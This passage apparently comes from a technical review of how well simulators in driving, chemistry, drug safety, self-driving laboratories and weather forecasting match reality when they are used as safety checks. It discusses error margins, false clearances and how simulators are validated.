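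Other researchers have replaced parts of the simulation with real equipment to find out where the errors arise. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three kinds of test on a small-scale vehicle. The driving system sometimes failed in software-only simulation where it succeeded in real driving, and sometimes the reverse. Putting a real vehicle in simulated surroundings reduced the errors in movement but not in perception. Mixed reality, in which the vehicle used real sensor input and only the obstacles were virtual, matched real driving most closely. This method helps in testing a vehicle before it goes into service, but it cannot be used to approve a manoeuvre in advance, because the vehicle has to carry out the manoeuvre during the test.

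Mixed-reality tests also do not always agree with real ones. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) describes a study of car-following and pedestrian crossings in which simulated, mixed-reality and real tests produced different safety violations. It also reports evidence that the gap between simulation and reality is larger at night and in rain than in daylight. A simulator that matches real tests in dry daylight may therefore need to be compared with real tests at night and in rain before it is used as a safety check for those conditions.

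### Waymo's track comparisons

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how the robotaxi company Waymo compares its simulator with a test track. Each time before it starts driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 simulated scenarios on the track with the same software. The car drives itself towards soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and the test continues even if the car hits one.

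Waymo requires its simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track, and in most scenarios the simulated car must be level with or ahead of the real one at each moment. In an emergency stop, a car that is further ahead has usually braked less, so an error in this direction tends to overstate the risk of a collision. Waymo also slows the simulated software to match its 95th-percentile computing times on the road.

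These criteria deliberately favour false alarms over false clearances. But the collision criterion compares only totals, so a simulator could meet it while predicting collisions in the wrong scenarios. A match between failure rates has the same weakness. A builder who wants to clear individual manoeuvres should require a match in each scenario. Even then, 70 cleared scenarios with no false clearance would show only that the false-clearance rate is below about 4%. That result would apply only to scenarios like those in the test, which leaves out high-speed collisions with other vehicles because they are too dangerous.

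Waymo also ran the full set of simulated tests about ten times with the same software. The aggregate collision score changed by no more than 1.5% in 95% of the comparisons. The simulator is therefore repeatable, but its results could still be consistently wrong.

### Disagreement between simulators

Checking a simulator against a second simulator is cheaper than checking it against a test track. If the two give different results for the same manoeuvre, at least one of them is wrong. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a lane-keeping system that took noticeably different paths in three simulators, although the road was the same in each and had only three curves in 70 m. Possible causes other than differences in the physics include software bugs, random variation within a simulator and poor synchronisation with the test program.

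*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) found that how much two simulators' results differ depends on the measure. The researchers ran the same tests of a driver-assistance system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, and scored each run in three ways. One score was fairly consistent between the simulators, another was consistent apart from a few outliers, and the third often differed. They recommend choosing scores that depend as little as possible on a simulator's internal details. A safety check can follow this advice only as long as the score still measures the harm.

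Disagreement between simulators is a good reason to withhold clearance, but agreement is weaker evidence for granting it, because simulators can share the same faults. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that agreement between them predicts the real outcome.

### Reconstructed crashes

Real crashes are another important source of test cases. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* describes a method that turned public crash reports into simulated tests. The simulated crashes matched the reports, and the tests exposed faults in DeepDriving, an open-source driving system.

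Companies also use reconstructions to test whether their software would have avoided a crash. Waymo has simulated its system in reconstructed fatal collisions, using the same platform as its collision-avoidance tests but with synthetic sensor data. Kusano and colleagues cite a result for a computer model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver. The model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk in such reconstructions when it took the role of the driver responding to someone else's mistake.

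A crash reconstruction can be checked against the real outcome when it uses the original drivers, but events diverge from the record once the simulator replaces one of them with an automated car. If the automated car brakes a second earlier, the other driver might swerve, and skid marks and crash reports can't show whether they would have. An accurate reconstruction therefore supports the simulated test's starting conditions but not its result. To check the result, a builder needs separate paired tests of how the car brakes and steers, and of how people react to it.

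### Learned driving simulators

Driving companies increasingly generate simulated sensor data with neural networks trained on recorded drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite a learned world model announced by Waymo, which can generate data for several kinds of sensor and respond to instructions about the scene. Of the studies they reviewed, 41 used learned or other generative methods to create or alter scenes and sensor data.

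These simulators have the same problem as reconstructed crashes. Suppose the recorded car stopped behind a parked van, but new software steers around the van. The simulator has to generate what was behind the van and how oncoming drivers would respond. It may reproduce the recording perfectly and still get either wrong. Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend testing learned simulators on viewpoints that are not in the recording, other road users' reactions, consistency over time and agreement between sensors.

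### What the rules require

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle rules, has issued guidelines for assessing automated driving. As Lambertenghi and colleagues summarise them, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones. They also recommend that manufacturers justify using a simulator beyond the scenarios in which it was validated. The second recommendation matters most for safety checks, because they are most useful in situations that nobody has tested.

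Euro NCAP publishes safety ratings for new cars. Its 2026 protocol for virtual testing requires evidence that the simulation model is good enough, as well as physical tests to verify the results. The protocol's set procedure allows idealised perception, in which the simulated car is given correct information about its surroundings instead of having to detect them.

That simplification can be reasonable for testing how a car brakes once it has detected a pedestrian. But it would have hidden the cause of the collision in Concord, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat the protocol as support for a limited assessment, not as evidence that a car's perception is reliable.

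Neither document provides a general way to convert simulator accuracy into accident risk, and Zhao and colleagues found no rigorous method for doing so. The evidence can also become outdated, because new driving software, a different sensor or an updated simulator can change which errors matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend recording which paired tests support each safety claim. After an update, the manufacturer can then identify the claims that need new tests without repeating every test.

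## Computational chemistry: errors in energies and what they do to a hazard estimate

Chemists can also simulate a plan before carrying it out. To check whether a mixture is safe to heat, they can compute how much energy its molecules would release by reacting, and how quickly. They compare the simulator with measurable quantities, such as heats, rates and densities, or with more accurate calculations, because they cannot follow the real molecules one by one as engineers can follow a car on a test track.

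### The chain of approximations

In quantum mechanics, the Schrödinger equation gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. The computation needed to solve it exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use a series of approximations instead.

Density functional theory (DFT) replaces the full description of the electrons with their density, a function that gives their concentration at each point in space. It then calculates the energy from the density using a functional, which is a rule that turns a whole function into a single number. DFT would be exact if the right functional were known, but one part of it, the exchange-correlation functional, is unknown. This part covers the quantum effects of electrons on one another, which are a small but crucial share of the energy. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep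 learning*, note that users have to choose among hundreds of approximations of it.

DFT is still too slow for long simulations of many atoms. A machine-learned potential is a faster model, usually a neural network, trained on DFT results to predict the energy and forces from the atoms' positions. A simulator then uses the forces to move the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second).

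The last approximation is finite sampling, which means that a simulation covers only a tiny part of the atoms' motion. Simulating 24 hours in femtosecond steps would take almost 10²⁰ steps, and the simulations described below cover a billionth of a second or less. Chemists therefore rarely wait for a slow reaction to happen in a simulation. They compute its barrier, the energy the molecules need to react, and calculate the rate from that.

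Researchers usually test learned potentials only against DFT, and DFT functionals only against more computationally demanding quantum calculations. *Errors that matter* (Kellner, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) compared both a functional and a learned potential with experimental data. For the energy needed to separate molecules into atoms, the common functional PBE had a typical error of 0.18 electronvolts per atom, and a learned potential trained on PBE had about twice that, 0.37. For the spacing of atoms in simple crystals, both had an error of 0.08 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The potential had probably copied the functional's error there, and a test against PBE would not have revealed it.

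### Errors in reaction energies and barriers

Chemists often give energies in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), where a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. For reactions that make or break bonds, they call an error below about 1 kcal/mol "chemical accuracy".

The table gives average absolute errors that Luise and colleagues report for eight functionals. The first two columns of errors cover the same family of reactions, and the last covers 13 cases known to be difficult for DFT. Hybrid functionals use more information about the electrons and require more computation.

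| Functional | Type | Reaction energies (kcal/mol) | Barriers (kcal/mol) | Difficult cases (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | cheaper | 2.80 | 7.84 | 8.46 |
| r²SCAN | cheaper | 2.97 | 7.01 | 7.88 |
| B97M-V | cheaper | 2.02 | 4.15 | 5.20 |
| Skala-1.1 | cheaper, machine-learned | 0.60 | 1.75 | 2.20 |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 1.98 | 5.10 | 10.58 |
| M06-2X | hybrid | 0.94 | 1.22 | 7.49 |
| ωB97X-V | hybrid | 1.51 | 1.69 | 6.52 |
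| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 0.87 | 1.33 | 5.40 |

Every functional is less accurate for barriers than for reaction energies. This is a problem for safety checks because the barrier determines how soon a reaction runs away.

Skala, from Microsoft, is a small neural network that replaces a hand-written exchange-correlation functional. Its first version was trained on about 150,000 energy differences, and its successor, Skala-1.1, on about 400,000, most of them from computationally demanding quantum calculations. Skala-1.1 has the lowest overall error of the eight on the benchmark behind these figures, and it takes as little computing time as a fast functional. But three hybrids do slightly better on this set of barriers.

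Some groups of molecules can also have errors much larger than the average. Skala-1.1's average error was 1.23 kcal/mol when it computed the energy needed to separate each of 200 small molecules into atoms. The average was only 0.92 kcal/mol for 183 of them, so the other 17 must have averaged roughly 4.5. The electrons in those 17 molecules have no single dominant arrangement, and Skala's training data lacked molecules of this kind. A safety check based on Skala would need a way to detect such molecules and avoid clearing them.

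The reference values in these tests are themselves calculations, and the ones used to train Skala are accurate only to about 1 kcal/mol. The tests also mostly cover fairly small molecules without metals. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, point out that Skala does not yet handle crystals or metal surfaces, where many industrial reactions take place. Their own machine-learned functional, CIDER26SS, handles both and correctly predicts where carbon monoxide attaches to a platinum surface, which standard fast functionals get wrong. It still does so when the researchers remove all data on solid platinum and its surfaces from the training set. A related version trained on molecules alone was about as accurate as established hybrids on reactions outside its training set.

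Abdallah and colleagues also cite an estimate that, because of these errors, the computed rate of ammonia synthesis can differ by up to a factor of 100 between functionals.

### What an energy error does to a time

Differences this large arise because a reaction rate depends exponentially on the barrier:

rate ∝ exp(−E/RT)

where E is the barrier, T the absolute temperature and R the gas constant. At 25 °C, RT is only 0.59 kcal/mol. An error of δ in the barrier therefore multiplies or divides the rate by exp(δ/RT).

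| Error in the barrier | Error in the rate at 25 °C | Error in the rate at 150 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kcal/mol | 5.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 2 kcal/mol | 29 times | 11 times |
| 3 kcal/mol | 160 times | 35 times |

Process engineers often describe the danger of a runaway reaction by its time to maximum rate. This is the time a reaction needs to reach its fastest point if no heat escapes. Teaching material from Purdue University gives the usual estimate:

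time = cRT² / (qE)

where c is the heat capacity of the mixture and q is its heat output at the starting temperature T. On a widely used scale from the engineer Francis Stoessel, a time above 24 hours means that a runaway is unlikely, and a time below 8 hours means that it is likely. The scale describes how long operators have to regain control. It is a substitute for a probability, because no direct measure of the probability of a runaway exists, as Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Assessment of runaway probability* explains. The instrument maker Mettler Toledo calls Stoessel's scale a generally accepted order of magnitude and warns users to estimate the time with the utmost caution.

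Suppose a simulator gives a time of 24 hours for a mixture stored at 25 °C. If it has overestimated the barrier by 1 kcal/mol, the real heat output is 5.4 times as high and the real time is about 4.4 hours. With an overestimate of 2 kcal/mol, the real time is 49 minutes. These figures leave out the effect of the E in the denominator, which changes them by only a few per cent. An error within chemical accuracy (1 kcal/mol) is therefore enough to move a mixture from Stoessel's safest class to the most dangerous one. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the other direction would cause a false alarm, with a computed time of 4.4 hours for a mixture whose real time is 24 hours.

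ωB97M-V, one of the best functionals in the table, has an average barrier error of 1.33 kcal/mol. If its errors are normally distributed with no bias, their standard deviation is about 1.67 kcal/mol. For a one-in-a-thousand risk in a case that barely passes the check, the margin formula gives 3.09 × 1.67, or 5.15 kcal/mol, which corresponds to a factor of about 6,000 in the rate. To ensure 24 hours at that level of risk, the check would have to require a computed time of about 16 years.

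Engineers also use TD24, the temperature at which the time to maximum rate is 24 hours. They compare it with the highest temperature the mixture could reach if the cooling failed. Suppose the barrier is 30 kcal/mol and the computed TD24 is 127 °C. If the barrier is overestimated by 1 kcal/mol, the real TD24 is about 13 °C lower. The one-in-a-thousand margin is nearly 70 °C, and some processes run far enough below their TD24 to allow a margin that large.

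Errors in the heat released matter much less, because the temperature rise is proportional to the heat. If a decomposition releases 60 kcal/mol, an error of 3 kcal/mol changes the computed temperature rise by 5%. A simulator can therefore be accurate enough to predict how severe a runaway would be but not how soon it would start.

Ranking similar mixtures is also easier than predicting a time to runaway, because an error the mixtures share partly cancels when they are compared. The standards organisation ASTM (2019) makes the same distinction in its practice for calculating times to runaway, which is meant for estimating relative hazards and making comparisons and "should not be used to predict actual performance".

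### Computed hazards compared with measured ones

Simple methods can be useful for estimating heats. Pasturenzi, Dellavedova and colleagues (2013), in *Thermochemical stability*, compared the program CHETAH with laboratory tests of 342 common chemicals. CHETAH estimates a molecule's energy by adding up standard values for its groups of atoms, without using quantum mechanics. It then searches for the combination of simple products, such as water, nitrogen and carbon dioxide, that would release the most heat. It combines this maximum heat release with three other indicators to rate the hazard as high or low.

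The researchers heated samples to 300 or 400 °C and recorded whether they gave off heat by decomposing.

| Class of chemical | Number | CHETAH rating "high" | Gave off heat in the test | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro compounds | 54 | 52 | 45 | 87% |
| Heterocyclic compounds | 53 | 33 | 12 | 60% |
| Aldehydes | 17 | 9 | 6 | 82% |
| Nitriles | 16 | 13 | 5 | 47% |
| Epoxides | 9 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
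| Peroxides | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Nine other classes | 187 | 3 | 2 | 98–100% |

In total, CHETAH rated 123 chemicals as highly hazardous, and 83 gave off heat. The agreement figures suggest that nearly all the disagreements were false alarms, about 40 of them, with few or no false clearances. This is expected from a program that assumes the worst possible products. CHETAH also overestimated the heat released, on average, for every class the researchers could analyse.

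This bias is in the safe direction, which makes CHETAH a good first filter. But the tests would have missed any chemical that decomposes only above the highest temperature tried. A "low" rating also doesn't cover reactions between two chemicals unless the user enters the mixture. Some of the indicators are crude. One counts the oxygen in a molecule regardless of how it is bonded, so it gives the same value for peracetic acid, which is explosive, and glycolic acid, which is not.

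More detailed theory plays a smaller part in industrial safety than its accuracy on benchmarks might suggest. *Evaluating the thermal stability of chemicals and systems* (Andriani, Pio and colleagues, 2024) describes calorimetry, which measures the heat a sample gives off as it is heated, as traditionally the most reliable method. It reports that practitioners hardly ever use theoretical models for safety without also using measurements. A calorimeter measures the heat from everything that happens in the sample, while a quantum calculation covers only the reaction steps that the chemist thought to include. In an autocatalytic decomposition, for example, the products speed up the reaction, so a calculation that omits this effect will predict too slow a runaway even if its energy barriers are exact.

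A simulator built on measured reaction rates can be much more accurate. In *Thermal Runaway of Chemical Reactors*, Misicko, Herrero and colleagues studied a tube in which methanol reacts with oxygen over a platinum–bismuth catalyst. They measured the rates of five reactions at low conversion and used them in a model of the whole reactor. The model predicted a runaway when the incoming gas reached 403.4 K (about 130 °C), and the real reactor ran away at 403 K. The predicted threshold for oxygen concentration was 4.9%, and the observed threshold was 5%.

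The agreement is probably less exact than it appears. The reported tests included feed temperatures of 398 K and 403 K, and oxygen concentrations of 4% and 5%, so the real thresholds could lie anywhere between those values. Still, a model with computed barriers would probably not do as well, because an error of 1 kcal/mol at 403 K changes a rate by a factor of about 3.5. The measured values also apply to only one catalyst, so the model would be wrong for a different catalyst unless the operator repeated the measurements. For the reaction that produces carbon dioxide and the most heat, the barrier was 76.9 kJ/mol (18 kcal/mol) with the best catalyst but only 26.7 kJ/mol (6 kcal/mol) with a catalyst that contained no bismuth.

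### Learned potentials tested on real minerals

Few researchers have tested learned potentials directly against experiments on a large scale. *UniFFBench* (Mannan, Bihani and colleagues, 2025) did so for six "universal" potentials, which are meant to work for almost any combination of elements. It simulated about 1,500 minerals with known structures for 50 trillionths of a second each, and counted a simulation as a failure if it broke down or its predictions were wrong by more than 100%.

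The potentials CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals, while ORB and MatterSim never failed. MACE and SevenNet completed about 95% of the simulations of minerals at extreme temperatures and pressures, but only about 75% of the simulations of minerals in which some atomic positions are randomly filled. A simulation that started with small errors in energy and force could still become unstable, so users had no advance warning of a failure.

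A simulation that finishes with a wrong answer is more dangerous than one that breaks down, because a breakdown is easy to notice and a safety check can treat it as a reason to block the plan. Mannan and colleagues put the acceptable error in density for practical use at 2 to 3%, and even the best potentials exceeded it. Two newer potentials trained on much more data, UMA and MACE-OMAT, completed every simulation but had average density errors of 5.3% and 6.9%. The study's averages leave out failed simulations, so they make potentials that fail often look better than they are.

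Mannan and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to gaps in the training data. The functional used to generate the data may also explain a good part of them, and more data from the same functional would not remove that part. In Kellner and colleagues' comparison, the PBE functional's typical error in atomic spacing was 0.08 Å. For a crystal whose pattern repeats every 4.5 Å, that is an error of 1.8% in length and more than 5% in volume.

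Accuracy in one property also did not imply accuracy in another. ORB was among the best at predicting density, but its errors in elastic constants, which describe how strongly a crystal resists being stretched or sheared, were above 80%. Mannan and colleagues suggest that this is because ORB predicts forces directly, while most potentials derive them from the slope of the energy, so ORB may not capture how the forces change when the crystal deforms. UMA computes stable structures but had an average error of 79% in Young's modulus, the standard measure of stiffness. Neither potential would be useful for checking whether a part will bend too far under load, even though both had passed a test of stability.

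### Systematic softening

Learned potentials also share a bias. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, describe a systematic softening, in which the potentials predict energies and forces that are too low outside their training data. If the energy is pictured as a landscape, stable structures lie in valleys and reaction barriers are the passes between them. The training data come mostly from in and around the valleys, and the potentials tend to make the slopes beyond them too gentle and the passes too low.

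Underestimating the barrier to a runaway reaction leads to a false alarm, but the same bias can cause a false clearance if safety depends on a reaction being fast enough. For example, manufacturers add inhibitors to some chemicals to stop them from reacting during storage. If the simulator underestimates the barrier to the inhibitor's reaction, it will predict that the inhibitor acts faster than it really does.

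The obvious remedy is to fine-tune the potential, which means training it further on the material in question. Wong and Yang tried this on a liquid containing choline chloride, citric acid and dissolved metal ions, which was unlike anything in the potential's training data. They compared two ways of collecting up to 50 extra DFT results. In the first, the original potential generated all the new arrangements of atoms. In the second, they retrained the potential after each of several short simulations and generated the next batch with the retrained version.

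Both methods used the same amount of data and simulated time. In the test simulations, the original potential's energies were too low by about 16 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom on average. The first method reduced this error to about 11 thousandths and the second to about 5. Simulations run with the biased potential had rarely reached the atomic arrangements that would have corrected it. Potentials trained by the first method also produced chemical reactions that do not exist. In a hazard check, such a reaction could look like a dangerous decomposition or a harmless way for the energy to escape.

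Machine-learning potentials are also less accurate for compressed materials. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding compression-extension error asymmetry in universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested eleven potentials against DFT on 1,286 of the minerals from UniFFBench. When they shrank the crystals by 10% in every direction, the typical error in the forces was 2.3 to 4.1 times as large as when they stretched them by 10%. Much of this difference arises because compression produces stronger forces. Among cases with equally strong forces, the ratio was only 1.1 to 1.5. But a damage limit depends on the absolute force, so a check on a material under high pressure or shock needs a larger margin than one on the same material at rest.

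### Error bars calibrated on experiments

Most error estimates for a learned potential describe only how far it may be from the DFT results it was trained on. Kellner and colleagues built an ensemble, which they call PET-UAFD, to estimate the error against experiments instead. They started with five learned potentials, each trained on a different functional, and combined them in weighted averages. They then adjusted the weights, and the range over which the weights could vary, to fit measured properties of 222 molecules and 44 solids, after removing outliers. The result is one best combination and four alternatives. To predict a quantity z, a user runs all five and takes

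σ² = Σ (zᵢ − z₀)²

as the squared error bar, where z₀ is the best combination's prediction and zᵢ are those of the alternatives. A faster version reaches nearly the same error bars from one simulation.

The test was hard because the researchers had calibrated the ensemble on molecules and solids but tested it on 21 liquids, including water, molten salt and many molten metals. The best combination predicted densities as accurately as the best of the five potentials, with an average error of 0.30 g/cm³, excluding arsenic, for which simulations with three of the five potentials broke down. The error bars were generally small for liquids with small errors and large for those with errors of 10% or more, so someone using the ensemble as a safety check could have withheld a verdict on the worst cases.

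Some error bars were too small. For the arrangement of atoms in molten salt, scandium and vanadium, the researchers suspect the measurements are wrong. But for the energies that hold solids together, the actual errors were about twice the predicted errors where the predicted errors were smallest. A safety check would be most likely to approve a plan in those cases. If the true standard deviation is twice the estimate, a margin meant to limit the risk to 0.1% allows a risk of about 6%.

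The five potentials were trained on existing data, so three of the five functionals are versions of PBE and two are versions of r²SCAN. If both groups are wrong in the same way, the potentials will agree and the error bar will be too small. Twenty-one liquids are too few to show how often that happens.

Machine learning potentials can also improve on DFT without being fitted to experiments. In *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026) give an example of a potential that was, though they note that many experts believe this is impossible. They trained one potential on several quantum methods, then applied a standard formula to its predictions to estimate what a better method would give. For an ammonia molecule turning inside out like an umbrella, the average error was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the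 best method in the training data. Errors this small would hardly affect a hazard estimate, but ammonia has only four atoms, and the reference was again a calculation.

### Binding energies and the limits of the experiments

Free energy perturbation, a simulation method used in drug design, compares how strongly two similar molecules bind to a protein, with errors close to those of experimental measurements. Binding strength matters for safety as well as effectiveness, because a drug that binds to the wrong protein can cause side effects. The simulator gradually changes one molecule into the other, once inside the protein and once in water. The difference between the two energy changes shows which molecule binds more strongly, and by how much. At 25 °C, a difference of 1.4 kcal/mol corresponds to a tenfold difference in binding strength.

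*The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations* (2023) tests these calculations on what its authors believe is the largest public collection of suitable data. They also surveyed how well experiments agree with each other, using groups of molecules that laboratories had tested with two or more techniques, and found that reproducibility varied widely. When the protein and drug structures were prepared carefully, the simulations were nearly as accurate as the survey found the experiments to be. The authors work for Schrödinger, which sells FEP+, the software they tested, so an independent test would carry more weight.

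The method does well partly because it compares similar molecules, so many errors cancel. This makes it better suited to ranking candidates than to clearing a single molecule as harmless, which requires the molecule's absolute binding strength to every protein through which it could cause harm. The result also depends on careful preparation. The affinities in the collection were already known, so predictions for molecules that nobody has yet made are a stricter test.

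As with repeated robot movements, disagreement between experiments limits how precisely a paired test can measure a simulator's error. If two laboratories' results typically differ by 1 kcal/mol, even a perfect simulator would appear to be wrong by a similar amount.

### Sorting drugs by their risk to the heart

Some drugs can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm by blocking channels that let charged atoms flow through the membranes of heart cells. The Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an initiative involving the FDA and other regulators, uses a simulated human heart cell to assess this risk. Laboratories measure how strongly a drug blocks several kinds of channel. The simulator computes the resulting currents over a heartbeat, and a score based on them places the drug in a low, intermediate or high risk class.

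CiPA's researchers chose 28 drugs that experts had already classified from clinical evidence, and used 12 to develop the score and 16 to test it. Testing on separate drugs is good practice, but 16 is a small sample. Even if the simulator classified all 16 correctly, its true misclassification rate could be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

A misclassification rate also combines false clearances, such as placing a high-risk drug in the low-risk class, with false alarms. The simulator covers only harm that arises from the channels it models, so a drug that damages the heart muscle in another way could still get the safest possible score.

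### Checks in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, an AI system chooses experiments and robots carry them out. There may be no trained chemist in the room to notice that a flask is heating up too fast. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) therefore calls for research in the field to make safety a priority as laboratories take on a wider range of chemical processes.

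*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a fixed sequence of checks before each operation. The AI system submits a request, and the control software reserves the equipment and records its current state. A digital twin of the laboratory then simulates the operation, and the software tests the result against limits on temperature and pressure, rules about which chemicals may be mixed, and zones that the robots must not enter. If the result passes, the robots act while sensors monitor them, and the software confirms the final state. If any step fails, the software aborts the operation and returns to the previous state. This rollback works for a reserved instrument or a database entry but not for mixed chemicals, so the simulation and the test have to catch a dangerous mixture before the robots act.

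*Safe-SDL* adds a second layer that corrects commands while an operation is running. For a temperature limit, a simple version of the rule is

rate of temperature rise ≤ γ × (limit − current temperature)

where γ sets how cautious the controller is. With a limit of 80 °C and γ at 0.1 per minute, a flask at 70 °C may warm by at most 1 °C per minute. If the AI system asks for more heating than that, the controller reduces it by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule.

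To apply the rule, the controller needs a model of how much heat the reaction produces. Suppose the model predicts enough to warm the flask by 0.5 °C per minute, so the controller allows the heater to add another 0.5 °C per minute. If the model's barrier is 1 kcal/mol too high, the real reaction runs about 4.3 times as fast as predicted at 70 °C, and the flask will warm by about 2.7 °C per minute instead of 1 °C. The sensors will soon detect this, and the controller will switch off the heater and start cooling. But the guarantee holds only if the cooling can remove heat faster than the reaction produces it, which it can't do in a runaway.

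Measuring the heat first is a better safeguard. Pasturenzi and colleagues' laboratory has used CHETAH since 1990 to screen every substance before testing its stability in a calorimeter. A self-driving laboratory could automate this routine by screening each new mixture with software, testing a few grams in a calorimeter and giving the simulator the measured heat and rate. The simulator would still have to correct for scale, because a small sample loses a larger share of its heat to its container than a full reactor does.

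## Weather forecasts: a simulator checked against reality every day

Weather services have the most complete record of how a physics simulator compares with reality. They run the same system every day and score every forecast, so nobody picks the test cases by hand. They can also count false alarms as easily as misses, because issuing a warning doesn't affect whether a storm arrives.

### From observation to score

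*From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes how the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts starts each forecast. Satellites, weather stations and aircraft supply observations, and the centre fills the gaps between them by combining them with a short forecast from an earlier run. The result, called an analysis, is an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the next forecast starts from it. When the forecast date arrives, the centre scores the forecast against a new analysis or against station measurements.

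An analysis is therefore partly a product of a simulator, which matters most for extreme weather. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used two standard datasets to count the cases in 2022 in which the temperature at a grid point exceeded its 1979–2017 record for that month and hour. One dataset contained about 623,000 such cases and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both.

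### Ensembles and reliability

Besides its single forecast, ECMWF runs an ensemble of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting states and physics. If 5 of 50 reach 40 °C, the estimated chance of reaching 40 °C is 10%.

In a well-tuned ensemble, the standard deviation of the runs (the spread) matches the typical error of their average. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, report a very good match for the large-scale flow about 5 km above the ground. Wessel and colleagues found that the spread was too small near the ground. For air temperature over land in 2022, it was only 65–70% of the actual error at short lead times and about 88% at five days. If errors are normally distributed and the spread is a third too small, a builder who uses it to set a margin for a one-in-a-thousand risk actually faces a risk of about 2%.

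People who use a forecast as a safety check need to know how uncertain that day's forecast is, so a match on average is not enough. Haiden and colleagues grouped forecasts by spread and compared each group's spread with its average error. A large spread was a good sign of a large error in forecasts six days ahead, but a much poorer sign in forecasts one day ahead.

Increasing the spread among runs can also cause problems. ECMWF's November 2024 upgrade increased it near the ground, which helped improve one-day wind forecasts by 12% in the northern winter. But some individual runs became too extreme, and ECMWF expects to reverse part of the change. A check that blocks a plan whenever any run crosses the limit would have produced more false alarms after the upgrade.

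Forecasters test their probabilities with a reliability diagram, which groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the event followed. Suppose a service issues 1,000 forecasts of a 10% chance of flooding. If 100 floods follow, the point lies on the diagonal, where stated probability matches observed frequency, and users can rely on the 10% figure. If 200 follow, the point lies above the diagonal, and the real risk behind a "10%" forecast is 20%. A user who should act on any risk above 15% under the cost-loss rule would then wrongly ignore all 1,000 forecasts.

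Telling these cases apart takes many forecasts. With only 20 forecasts, a perfectly reliable service would still see four or more floods 13% of the time. With 200, the expected numbers of floods are 20 and 40, so chance would rarely make one case look like the other. Distinguishing a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 10,000 forecasts, or 27 years of daily forecasts for one place. Reliability is also not enough by itself, because a service that gave the long-run average chance of flooding every day would be reliable but wouldn't help anyone decide when to leave.

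The US National Hurricane Center publishes reliability diagrams for its forecasts of whether a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) covers the 664 forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The two-day probabilities were generally reliable. When the seven-day forecasts gave a 10–30% chance, cyclones formed more often than forecast. Because the center updates its forecasts every six hours, many of the 664 concern the same disturbance, so they are weaker evidence than 664 independent forecasts would be.

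### How large the errors are

Rain is harder to predict than the large-scale flow. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the score for ECMWF's single forecast of daily rainfall drops to 45 after three to four days. After about a week, the ensemble's rain forecasts are only about 10% better than a forecast based on past climate. The share of ensemble temperature forecasts with an error score above 5 °C has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years, but it is still about twice as high in winter as in summer.

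Learned simulators now predict the large-scale flow better on average than physics-based ones. ECMWF's own learned simulator, AIFS, became operational in February 2025. Haiden and colleagues put the lead at about a third of a day, so a learned forecast for five days ahead is roughly as good as a physics-based one for four and two-thirds. The lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the learned simulators on recent data.

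Hurricane forecast errors are easier to picture. The table gives the average errors of the National Hurricane Center's official Atlantic forecasts, which human forecasters write after consulting many simulators.

| Lead time | Position error, 2025 (km) | Position error, 2020–24 (km) | Wind error, 2025 (km/h) | Wind error, 2020–24 (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 37 | 43 | 11 | 9 |
| 1 day | 60 | 64 | 17 | 14 |
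| 2 days | 99 | 109 | 25 | 19 |
| 3 days | 158 | 166 | 29 | 20 |
| 4 days | 205 | 238 | 32 | 23 |
| 5 days | 300 | 343 | 38 | 25 |

Forecasts of position were better than usual in 2025, but forecasts of wind speed were worse, partly because the storms' winds were harder to predict than usual. About 10% of the forecasts involved rapid intensification, in which a storm's winds increase by at least 56 km/h in a day. A simple statistical baseline, which the center uses to measure how difficult a season was, had wind errors up to 90% larger than usual. A builder who had estimated the scatter from the previous five years would have set the margin too small for 2025.

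Suppose an official wants to rule out hurricane-force winds (119 km/h) and accepts a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong. One day ahead, the margin formula gives about 31 km/h for the 2025 errors if they are normally distributed, so the official could rule out a hurricane when the forecast is 88 km/h or less. Five days ahead, the forecasts were on average 16 km/h too low, and the margin grows to about 89 km/h. The forecast would then have to be 30 km/h or less, which is too weak for a tropical storm. Forecast errors for weak storms may be smaller than these averages, but the center's five-day errors are skewed towards winds stronger than forecast, which calls for a larger margin.

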